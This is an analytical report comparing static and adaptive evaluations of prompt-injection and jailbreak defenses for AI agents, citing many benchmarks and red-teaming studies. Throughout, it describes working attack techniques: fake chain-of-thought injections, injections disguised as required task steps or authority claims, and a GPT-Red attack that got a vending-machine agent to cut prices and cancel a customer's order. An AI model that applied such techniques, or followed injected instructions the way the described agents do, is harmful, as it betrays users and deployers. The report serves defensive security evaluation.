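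A small gap can also mean that the defense was already failing against static attacks. Ma and colleagues found that, on GPT-4o-mini, the stock attack succeeded against Spotlighting 52% of the time and AutoDojo succeeded 47% of the time. AutoDojo's rate is lower because they required it to submit something new, even when a stock attack worked better. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so for a company choosing a defense, the higher rate matters more than the gap.

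The gap also depends on the kind of defense. An attacker can reword an injection until a filter misses it, but rewording doesn't help much if the agent isn't allowed to send the money. This is why CaMeL's row in the table shows no gap.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the mix of test cases. AutoDojo's 28.0% for PIGuard is an average of 56% in banking, 15% in Slack and 9% in travel. Nasr and colleagues left out banking because they considered it less realistic. Ma and colleagues left out the office workspace because their agents too often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

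### How often is a defense that passes static tests weak?

Nasr and colleagues report AgentDojo results for 28 combinations of a model and an added defense. A company that accepted any defense with a static ASR of 5% or less would accept 16 of them. Under the search attack, all 16 had an ASR of at least 47%.

The same limit gives a very different result with AutoDojo. Of Ma and colleagues' 50 combinations on AgentDojo, 37 would pass the static test. Only 11 of those 37 would fail the same limit under the adaptive attack, and only three had an adaptive ASR above 10%. Many of the 37 involved models that resisted the attacks without help, and others were system-level defenses. The share of passing defenses that fail under adaptive attack therefore ranges from about 30% to 100%, depending on the attacker and on the defenses and models sampled.

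Neither sample is random. Nasr and colleagues wanted to show that current evaluations mislead, and they matched each defense with an attack they expected to beat it. They left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attack was bound to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. That is a sensible technical reason, but it removed the defenses most likely to survive. Five of the paper's authors had also worked on CaMeL. It is probably also easier to publish a successful attack on a defense than a failed one.

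Even if a random sample of 12 defenses contained no sound ones, a sizable share of all defenses could still be sound. If 22% were, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time. Including the other studies adds less evidence than it might seem to, because they keep testing the same defenses. Protect AI's detector, for instance, appears in three of them.

One apparent exception is RETA, a defense that He and colleagues trained to check each action against the user's request. None of their six adaptive attacks beat it more than 7.5% of the time on either model. But they were testing their own defense, and 7.5% is three cases out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate of about 18%. None of these studies attacked RETA with a budget like Nasr and colleagues'.

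Weak defenses also vary widely in how often they fail. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others. A company could reasonably prefer the models that failed less often, even though none was secure.

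The evidence doesn't support a single percentage for the gap between static and adaptive results across all defenses. But if a defense relies on prompt wording, training or filtering, and a company knows only that the attacks in a fixed suite almost never succeeded against it, the company should expect a well-resourced attacker to get through.

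## How quickly do fixed suites go stale, and why?

Suppose the security team gives its 200 test emails to the engineers who maintain the filter. The engineers add them to the filter's training data, and the following week the suite's attack success rate (ASR) has dropped from 1% to zero. The assistant may be slightly safer, but the rate fell mostly because the engineers trained the filter on the test emails. Anyone who sees only the two scores won't know this and will conclude that the assistant is safer.

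Attackers keep writing new emails. If they switch from fake invoices to forged calendar invitations, and the suite has none, the score will stay at zero while the assistant gets less safe.

A fixed suite goes stale when defenders train on its attacks or similar ones, because scores then improve faster than security. It also goes stale when attackers move to methods the suite lacks, since security gets worse but the score doesn't change.

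### What a defense learns from published attacks

A defense trained on published attacks may learn to recognize them by features that have little to do with what makes them attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such shortcuts in two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, and in five filters. They tested the defenses only on harmless text, so every refusal was a mistake.

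In one experiment, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Without that training, it refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. Attacks in the training data often come after the legitimate text, and the model seems to have learned to treat any late text as an attack. The effect varied with both the defense and the model. With SecAlign, Llama 3 refused 34% of the second questions, while a Mistral model refused about 90%.

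Words that are common in attacks, such as "override", can make the filters flag harmless prompts. Li and colleagues tested the filters on 113 harmless prompts containing such words. Protect AI's detector flagged 54% of them and Lakera's filter flagged 58%. With the words removed, the rates fell to 24% and 48%. The words therefore account for more than half of Protect AI's false alarms but less than a fifth of Lakera's, so something else about these prompts must also trigger Lakera's filter. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged far fewer prompts, 11.5% with the words and 1.7% without them.

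Training produces these shortcuts because it rewards only correct labels. If nearly every attack in the data arrives late and contains a familiar phrase, a model can label the data correctly without learning anything about what the sender wants. It will also do very well on a suite whose attacks share those features.

Li and colleagues measured false alarms, not missed attacks, so their results are only indirect evidence about security. But if a word makes a filter more likely to flag a text, leaving that word out of an attack should make the filter less likely to flag it. That would fit PIGuard's failure in AutoDojo, where it let through an injection that contained nothing resembling a command.

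### Published and unpublished prompts

A more direct check is to compare a filter's results on published prompts with its results on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did this with 1,300 published prompts and 145 that the researchers wrote for the study. The filter Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the published prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. That 57-point drop is far too large to be chance, even with 145 new prompts.

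The researchers suspect that the filter was overfitted to public benchmarks, and perhaps had some of the test prompts in its training data. However, the new prompts were also harder. Most of the published ones were openly harmful, while the new ones put the harmful request in a plausible context, so some of the drop would probably have occurred even with a filter that had never seen any of the prompts. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed new prompts written in the old style. A company choosing a filter might not care much about the cause, because the 91% score was a poor guide to new attacks either way.

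*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop in F1 for Protect AI's detector. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The detector scored 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, where it caught none of the harmful ones.

This zero is limited evidence that the detector's training data had gone out of date. Protect AI built the detector to find injected instructions, and JailbreakBench's plain requests for harmful things don't contain any, so it may have failed because the task was different. *GuardNet* also introduces a competing detector, which is another reason for caution. The perfect score is more useful, because a company that had seen only that test might have believed the detector caught everything.

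### When more attacks don't help

Developers often train a defense on attacks that automated tools have found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more attacks produce a better defense, using two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each of which trains a language model to write injections. The researchers ran both tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

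The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it for completing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks not used in training. One was fixed, and the other two could each make about 250 attempts per case. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 cases, or 47.5%. For the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection, the figure was 11 cases, or 27.5%.

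The researchers chose these hard cases because simple attacks had already worked against the unprotected model in them (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). An average over all of AgentDojo would probably be lower.

The sample is also small. A gap of eight cases in 40 is about 1.8 standard errors if the two results are independent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks did worse in three of the four comparisons, but every difference after the first was only one or two cases. On the Llama model, the two tools had also collected nearly the same number of attacks. So the study doesn't show that a larger collection makes a defense worse. But the lack of a clear improvement from 2,850 extra attacks on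 Qwen3-4B still needs explaining.

According to He and colleagues, this happened because many of the attacks were rewordings of a few techniques. Once a tool finds a technique that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns a reward each time it reuses that technique on another task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool achieved this variety by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

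To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack. They combined similar descriptions into a short list of techniques and had a second model grade how well that list explained the attacks in ChatInject, a set that neither tool had used. If the tools had kept finding new techniques, the grade should have risen as the collections of attacks grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's grade leveled off at about 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine stages.

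The researchers also built their own tool, which gets an extra reward for a successful attack that the existing list doesn't account for. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the others, and its grade reached about 0.6. After the same training, the worst attack hijacked the model in eight of the 40 cases. That supports their explanation, because training on the largest collection gave the best defense once that collection was more varied. But they were testing their own method, the grades depend on a language model's judgment, and the collections differed in other ways too.

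If they are right, a large suite can go stale as quickly as a small one, because a defense that learns to resist three techniques will also pass thousands of tests that reword those three.

### Fixed disguises and attackers who move on

Attackers have no reason to keep using methods that defenders have learned to stop. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested how well old and new methods work on two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The study, first published in June, used the open-source tool HackAgent to attack the models with 7,826 harmful requests.

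Franco tried four kinds of attack. Fixed disguises put each request through six ready-made transformations, including encoding it, splitting it into pieces and wrapping it in a well-known role-play. In one-shot persuasion, an attacking model rewrites the request using appeals such as authority, but isn't shown the reply. The other two methods are adaptive. In iterative rewriting, the attacking model revises the prompt after reading each refusal. In tree search, it writes several versions and develops the promising ones further.

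Franco later added Fable 5.1 and had five judge models review every apparent success, counting only those that at least four judges confirmed. The updated success rates are:

| Attack | Adapts to replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative rewriting | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
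| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row counts each of the six disguises as a separate attempt, while the table counts all of tree search's tries at a request as one. This exaggerates the gap but explains only part of it. Even if the 80 disguised attempts that worked on Opus 4.8 had each been for a different request, they would cover only 1% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search.

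Franco's claim that adaptive attacks supplied almost all the confirmed jailbreaks is true only if one-shot persuasion counts as adaptive. The share is then 94% for Opus 4.8 and 97% for Fable 5, compared with about 76% and 92% for the two methods that respond to refusals. Persuasion is a useful comparison because its prompts are newly written but don't adapt to anything. On Opus 4.8 it did much better than the fixed disguises, so new wording alone gave the attacker a considerable advantage.

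Both models would have scored nearly perfectly on a suite of those disguises. Franco attributes this to safety training that has largely fixed well-known weaknesses. The study didn't test older models, so it can't show how much less effective the disguises have become, but the role-play disguise belongs to a family that worked well in 2023.

### Falling scores on the same two models

0DIN, a program that pays researchers for jailbreaks, keeps a catalog of those it receives and replays them on new models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The catalog is a fixed suite, and Franco's tests cover two of the same models, so we can roughly compare how much each kind of attack declined.

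From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the number of working jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalog fell by 88%. Success with Franco's fixed disguises fell by 79% and with one-shot persuasion by 86%, but success with tree search fell by only 41%. Much of the drop for tree search came from Fable 5 returning no answer to many prompts. Among the prompts each model answered, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. An empty reply still protects against the attacker, so 41% is the fairer estimate of how much security improved. A company that relied on the catalog would have thought the improvement was about twice as large.

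The comparison has several weaknesses. 0DIN's testing of Fable 5 ended early, so 11 is a minimum, and Hall doesn't give the size of the catalog. 0DIN also sells a scanner, which gives it an interest in showing that catalogs are useful. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which attacks it trained on, so the scores may have improved for reasons other than training on known jailbreaks.

### The Fable 5 bypass and its patch

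0DIN's testing ended early because Anthropic withdrew the model. What happened next shows how quickly a developer can make a new attack outdated.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its main protection against misuse for hacking is a set of classifiers that run separately from the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government bodies, private organizations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

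Within three days, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and that this doesn't disable the classifiers. It also said that some of the published answers didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only publicly available information. The two sides disagreed partly because they defined a bypass differently. Pliny counted answers on forbidden topics, while Anthropic counted only answers that got past the classifiers and gave real help with something dangerous.

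On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Hall blamed Pliny's jailbreak for the order, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes it to a different technique, described in a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic had earlier said the technique was essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same.

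The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too general to help an attacker.

The 99% figure covers only that one technique, which Anthropic trained the classifier to stop, so it doesn't measure how often other techniques would work. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it tested, or whether anyone tried to adapt the technique to the new classifier. It says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong, but it gives no numbers for those tests.

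The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which isn't surprising, since the technique looked so much like an ordinary request to fix code. Three weeks after the launch, an attack serious enough to get the model taken off the market almost never worked. Any suite that includes that attack will now make Fable 5 look a little safer than it is.

### How long do attacks keep working?

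The best direct measurements of how long jailbreaks last come from 2023 and early 2024. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected jailbreak prompts shared online and tested them on dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions. On the November version, 71% of them succeeded less than 10% of the time. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

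The researchers then combined some of the failed jailbreaks with harmless questions, such as what one plus one is. The November version refused those too, apparently because of the jailbreak text rather than the question. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard.

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested the same three versions of GPT-3.5 and compared handwritten jailbreaks with an automated method that writes new ones for each version. The handwritten jailbreaks became less effective with the updates, while the automated method succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three versions. A fixed suite of handwritten jailbreaks would therefore have shown a big improvement in security over those eight months, even though an attacker using the automated method would have noticed little difference.

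*JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated a set of attacks every two weeks. Nearly all of them became less effective on GPT-3.5 after OpenAI updated the model in February 2024. Most of the decline came with that update rather than gradually as the attacks got older. Methods that search for a working prompt were fairly stable by comparison.

Filters can decline more slowly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a jailbreak detector on attacks from a ten-month period. With the detector set to flag only one harmless prompt in 1,000, detection fell from 99.8% to 94.5% as the attacks changed, so the share of attacks it missed rose more than 25-fold. Regular retraining on new examples helped, even when the detector labeled them itself, provided it had started with enough data. The data covered only single-message jailbreaks that work for many different requests, and longer or more specialized attacks might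 change faster.

This is the clearest example of attackers moving away from a suite. If the detector's developers had kept testing it on attacks from the start of the period, its score would have stayed close to 99.8%, because neither the detector nor the test would have changed. They saw the decline only because they kept collecting new attacks.

Benchmarks go stale at different rates for different models. AgentDojo's stock attack almost never works on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, but it works on Gemini 2.5 Pro often enough to show whether a defense stops it. For defenses that rely on training, He and colleagues moved their fixed-attack results to an appendix because earlier studies had reported attack success rates close to zero.

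### Is there a half-life?

There is no general half-life that a security team could use to decide how often to replace its suite, because decay rates vary too widely, as two of these results show. Between the June and November versions of GPT-3.5, 71% of the shared jailbreaks stopped working, which implies a half-life of a little under three months if the loss was steady. The detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* lost 5.3 points over ten months, and at a steady rate of loss its detection rate would take more than ten years to halve.

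The first number is for attacks on a model that its developer was updating, and the second is for a detector facing attacks that other people were changing. Neither process was really steady. Counting releases instead of months doesn't help much, since the number of working jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalog fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and by 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

Published jailbreaks can lose most of their effectiveness after a single update, so a sudden improvement in the score after an update is worth checking with newly written attacks. A score that hasn't changed for six months is worth checking the same way, since attackers may have switched to other methods.

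### Stale measures and working regression tests

Even a test that is useless for estimating security can still catch regressions, which are old faults that return after a change. The technique from the Amazon report is now a poor measure of how secure Fable 5 is. But Anthropic has said it will keep adjusting the classifier to reduce false alarms, and an adjustment could let the technique through again. If Anthropic replayed the same prompts after each change and the share blocked fell from 99% to 80%, it would know something had gone wrong, whatever new methods attackers had found.

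It can be a mistake to throw away tests that a model passes easily, because a later version may do worse on them. One-shot persuasion worked only 0.42% of the time on Fable 5, so a team might well have dropped that test as out of date, but the same attack worked 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1. Other weaknesses shrank in the newer version. For example, the success rate of tree search on requests involving child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

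Franco had switched to a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, so some of the rise in persuasion's success may be due to better prompts. Franco is confident that Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable to persuasion, but not about how much more. Replaying the persuasion prompts from the first round would have removed this doubt, because the only difference would have been the model being tested. Canned attacks have this advantage over newly written ones, as long as nobody has trained the new model on them.

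The grader has to stay the same too. In June, using a majority vote of three judges, Franco reported that tree search succeeded 11.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. When the five new judges graded the same recorded attacks, the success rate was 8.5%. A team that changed graders between two runs might think its defense had improved by three percentage points. It can avoid this mistake by saving the replies from the first run and regrading them with the new grader.

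The expected results also need maintenance. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures severity partly by how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. Today it would rate zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw. Anthropic also says that what its classifiers block may change. When a stored prompt that used to be blocked gets through, the cause may be a fault or a deliberate decision, so the team needs a record of which requests it still intends to block.

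A suite is too stale even to catch regressions if the model alone resists nearly all of its attacks, because the filter could then fail without changing the score.

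## How much assurance do adaptive tests give?

Suppose the security team stops using its 200 test emails and hires an outside firm to attack the email assistant for two weeks. If the firm extracts the budget figures even once, the team knows the assistant has a weakness. The team learns much less if the firm fails, because the defense may be strong or the firm may not be very good.

### When the attacker fails

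Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much can depend on the attacker. One of its tests measures how well a model resists injections while it operates a computer through the graphical interface. The attacker is Shade, an adaptive tool from the security firm Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and lessons from human testers.

Shade never succeeded against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, when the model used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it acts. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan to get a stronger version of Shade. Given 200 attempts at each goal, the new version achieved 78.6% of its goals against the same model in the same mode. From the earlier result alone, a reader could have concluded that Opus 4.5 was immune.

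Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, did not credit their defense when an attack failed. The defense trains a model to behave, when it reads an injection, as it would have without one. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, it cut a Gemma model's attack success rate (ASR) from 39.5% to 1.0%, and clean utility fell by only one point. The researchers then tried PISmith, which trains a language model to write injections. For most combinations of model and defense, the attacking model's reward stayed at exactly zero.

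The researchers wrote that a failed optimization run is not evidence of robustness. They left their failed runs out of the results rather than report an adaptive attack success rate of zero, and they limited their claims to static attacks.

A reward of zero is weak evidence that a defense works, because this kind of attacker learns from differences between its attempts' scores. If every attempt scores zero, the attacker has nothing to learn from and doesn't improve. *PISmith* (2026) reports that an attacking model trained with a standard method against Meta SecAlign earned almost no reward and stopped exploring. PISmith changes the training to keep the model experimenting, and the model's reward then rose steadily against the same target.

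Suppose one in 10,000 of an attacker's early emails would get the budget figures out of the assistant. An attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 90% chance of sending none that work, and would then have no successful email to improve. Someone with more patience or a better first guess might find one and improve it.

Testers can at least check that their attacker works by running it on the undefended model first. AgentDojo's stock attack succeeds against the undefended Gemma model 39.5% of the time, so an adaptive attacker that succeeds less often is no use for judging a defense. An attacker that passes this check may still be too weak, since the defended model is a harder target.

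### Weak attackers and strong ones

Hofer and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the attacker, using 80 AgentDojo cases. They compared GCG, which uses gradients, with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search method. In TAP, as in the search attack Nasr and colleagues used, one language model writes the injections and another scores the results. The program keeps up to eight of the best injections, asks for three variations on each, and repeats this to a depth of five. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded up to 45.2% of the time and GCG up to 24.1%. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded at most 4.7% of the time.

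In those TAP results, GPT-5 was also the attacking model. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker and everything else unchanged, the same version of TAP succeeded only 10.7% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 0.4% on GPT-5. A team using the cheaper attacker would have underestimated TAP's success rate against GPT-5 by a factor of more than ten.

Some attacks failed for reasons unrelated to the target. GPT-5-mini's safety training often made it refuse to write injections, and at first about 47% of its final injections were empty or contained a refusal. Some of its injections included a warning to the target that they were prompt injections. New instructions and a change to the scoring lowered the share of empty or refused injections to about 23%. Only about half of the attacks that the scoring model marked as successful against Qwen3-4B had worked, so the search could waste effort on attacks that had failed.

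The two targets also had different weaknesses. Qwen3-4B often obeyed the first injection that claimed authority. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims, and it often asked a clarifying question instead of acting, which stopped the attack. An attacker who relied only on claims of authority would almost always have failed against GPT-5. The injections that did work looked like part of the user's task, such as payment details on a bill, or a step supposedly required before the calendar would accept a new event.

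### Repeated attempts

Hofer and colleagues used two forms of TAP, one that writes a separate injection for each case and one that writes reusable text that has to work across many cases. On GPT-5, their average success rates were almost identical, at 4.5% and 4.7%. But over four runs, the reusable text worked at least once in 30% of the cases, compared with about 14% for the tailored injections. That difference matters more than the average to an attacker who can try several times.

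If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In Anthropic's test with the stronger version of Shade, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The formula predicts a success rate of 86% within ten attempts and almost exactly 100% within 200, but the observed rate at 200 attempts was 78.6%. Shade could refine its attacks as it went, which should have pushed the rate above the prediction.

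The most likely explanation is that some goals are much harder than others. All the 200-attempt figures for this test are multiples of one-fourteenth, which fits a set of 14 goals, so 78.6% would be 11 of them. Suppose three goals were impossible and each attempt at the other 11 had a 22.7% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt would then be 17.8%, as in the real test. The share of goals achieved would reach 73% by the tenth attempt and level off at 78.6%. The real goals probably vary more in difficulty than this, and the three that Shade never achieved may only have needed more attempts or a better attacker.

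If an attacker just repeats the same kind of attempt, putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates the danger whenever cases differ in difficulty. Anthropic's browser test, which allows ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios, is another example. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, 20.5% of attempts succeeded. The formula would predict at least one success in 90% of scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 54%.

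A company therefore needs to know the rates for both one attempt and many. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 28.0% against Opus 4.5, but after 200 attempts the attacker had achieved 78.6% of its goals against each model. Anthropic's safeguards, which detect likely injections and alert the model, cut the single-attempt rate on Opus 4.6 to 9.7%, but the attacker still achieved 57.1% of its goals within 200 attempts.

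Even these rates are rough, because they come from only 14 goals. Eleven successes out of 14 are compatible with a true rate from 49% to 95%, and that range applies only to goals like those tested.

### What the AI companies report

Anthropic's card gives separate results for the settings in which an agent reads untrusted text. The following rates are for models using extended thinking. When there was more than one attempt, the rate is how often at least one succeeded.

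| Setting | Attempts | Added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | Off | 0.3% | 0% |
| Coding | 200 | Off | 10.0% | 0% |
| Coding | 200 | On | 7.5% | 0% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 28.0% | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | On | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| Browser | 10 | Off | 18.8% | 2.1% |

Someone selling a product built on Opus 4.6 could truthfully quote an attack success rate of either 0% or 78.6%. The coding figures appear to come from a set of 40 goals, so the true rate behind the 0% could be as high as about 7%, even for this attacker. Anthropic says real attacks would probably succeed less often than 78.6%, because the test uses a strong attacker optimized against Claude, a simplified scenario, and injections that the model can always find.

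In early 2026, buyers couldn't easily compare these results with other companies' results. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on prompt injection benchmarks, but didn't break them down by setting or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates. Outside testers sometimes supplied the missing information. Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2 against jailbreaks, a different kind of attack, and found that their success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns of conversation.

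Anthropic's later models did much better on some of these tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attempts in the graphical interface succeeded 0.43% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. But a buyer can't infer from the single-attempt rate how the model would fare against 200 attempts. The success rate would grow to about 58% if every attempt had the same small chance, but would hardly grow at all if the successes all came from a few easy cases. An attacker who learned between attempts could do better than either estimate.

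The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) quotes a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both rates are higher than the earlier 0% for Opus 4.6, but this may not mean that newer models got worse, since Anthropic has changed its attackers before and a rate per attempt means something different from a rate per goal. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety. It also had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external prompt injection benchmark.

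The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% for similar scenarios, and how reassuring it is depends on the attacker, as the earlier zero for Opus 4.5 showed. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later card, says that resistance to indirect injection improved again. Anthropic has since replaced those models too (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a company should look for figures on the exact version it plans to use.

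### GPT-Red

OpenAI has gone furthest in building its own attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, describes a model built to find prompt injections that work on other models. OpenAI said it built the model because human red teaming takes too long and because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to perfect to show further progress.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacker and the models defending against it learn at the same time. In each scenario, GPT-Red controls a piece of text, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file, and earns a reward if its injection works. The defenders earn a reward for resisting and for finishing their own task, so they can't win by refusing to do anything. Once the defenders learn to resist an attack, that attack stops earning rewards, and GPT-Red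 has to find another. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs for improving a model after its initial training.

By the end, GPT-Red could beat nearly every model that OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI also tested it in a copy of a public hacking arena whose scenarios it hadn't trained on. It found an attack that worked on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human red teamers did so in 13%. People had beaten the search program in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, so this result suggests automated attackers have improved a lot. However, OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many attempts each side had.

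In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated copy to practice on, where it could see the agent's tool calls. Its attack then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it fails a sixth as often as the best OpenAI model from four months earlier. It scores above 97% on several tests of indirect injection, covering developer tools and web browsing. OpenAI says the training didn't reduce the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

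The 0.05% is also a rate per injection. If each of GPT-Red's attempts independently had a 0.05% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower if the successes come from a few easy scenarios.

### Learning one attacker

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *GPT-Red* that they built the system both to evaluate OpenAI's models and to improve them. A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks may have learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, so it could do well on new attacks from GPT-Red without resisting other attackers as well.

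OpenAI's own figures give some reason to worry. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct injection called Fake Chain-of-Thought, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's private reasoning, so the model may treat the attacker's plan as its own. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says only that the rate is below 10%. If it is close to 10%, these attacks work about 200 times as often as GPT-Red's average direct injection. But the rate could be far lower, and it may come from a different set of scenarios than the average.

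Self-play should make this problem smaller than it is for simpler tools. The tools that He and colleagues tested kept rewording a few techniques. GPT-Red couldn't do that for long because its opponents were learning too, and OpenAI used a varied group of them. The improvement on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test also suggests that GPT-5.6 learned to resist attacks unlike GPT-Red's, unless that test's attacks closely resemble them.

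*SecPO* (2026) trained a Qwen model to resist adaptive attacks and cut their success rates by about a factor of ten. In many of the attacks that still worked, the injection presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. The agent also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks on a benchmark called DTaP, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed those attacks.

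The natural remedy is to test the model with an attacker that had no part in its training. Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark partly does this for Anthropic, which can't see the scenarios or its own models' responses. The benchmark reuses attacks that worked on several models in a public contest, so the set of attacks is fixed, although the results cover up to 100 attempts.

On this benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 21.7% success rate at 100 attempts with extended thinking and 14.8% without it. Anthropic didn't see this pattern in its other injection tests and couldn't examine the responses to find out why it occurred here. Keeping the benchmark secret makes its scores more trustworthy but harder to explain or act on.

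### Cost, repeatability and access

Adaptive tests take a lot of time and money, which is a problem for small companies. Hofer and colleagues used only 80 cases to keep the cost manageable, and ran each attack on each case four times. The tailored version of TAP averaged 0.6 hours per run, so testing a single target would take about 190 hours. GCG would take about 480. Few organizations could pay for anything like GPT-Red's training.

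The results are also hard to repeat. They can change with the attacking model, its instructions, the scoring model and the random starting point. If a supplier retires or updates the attacking model, next year's test won't be the same as this year's. A team can save the successful injections and replay them, but that would be a canned test.

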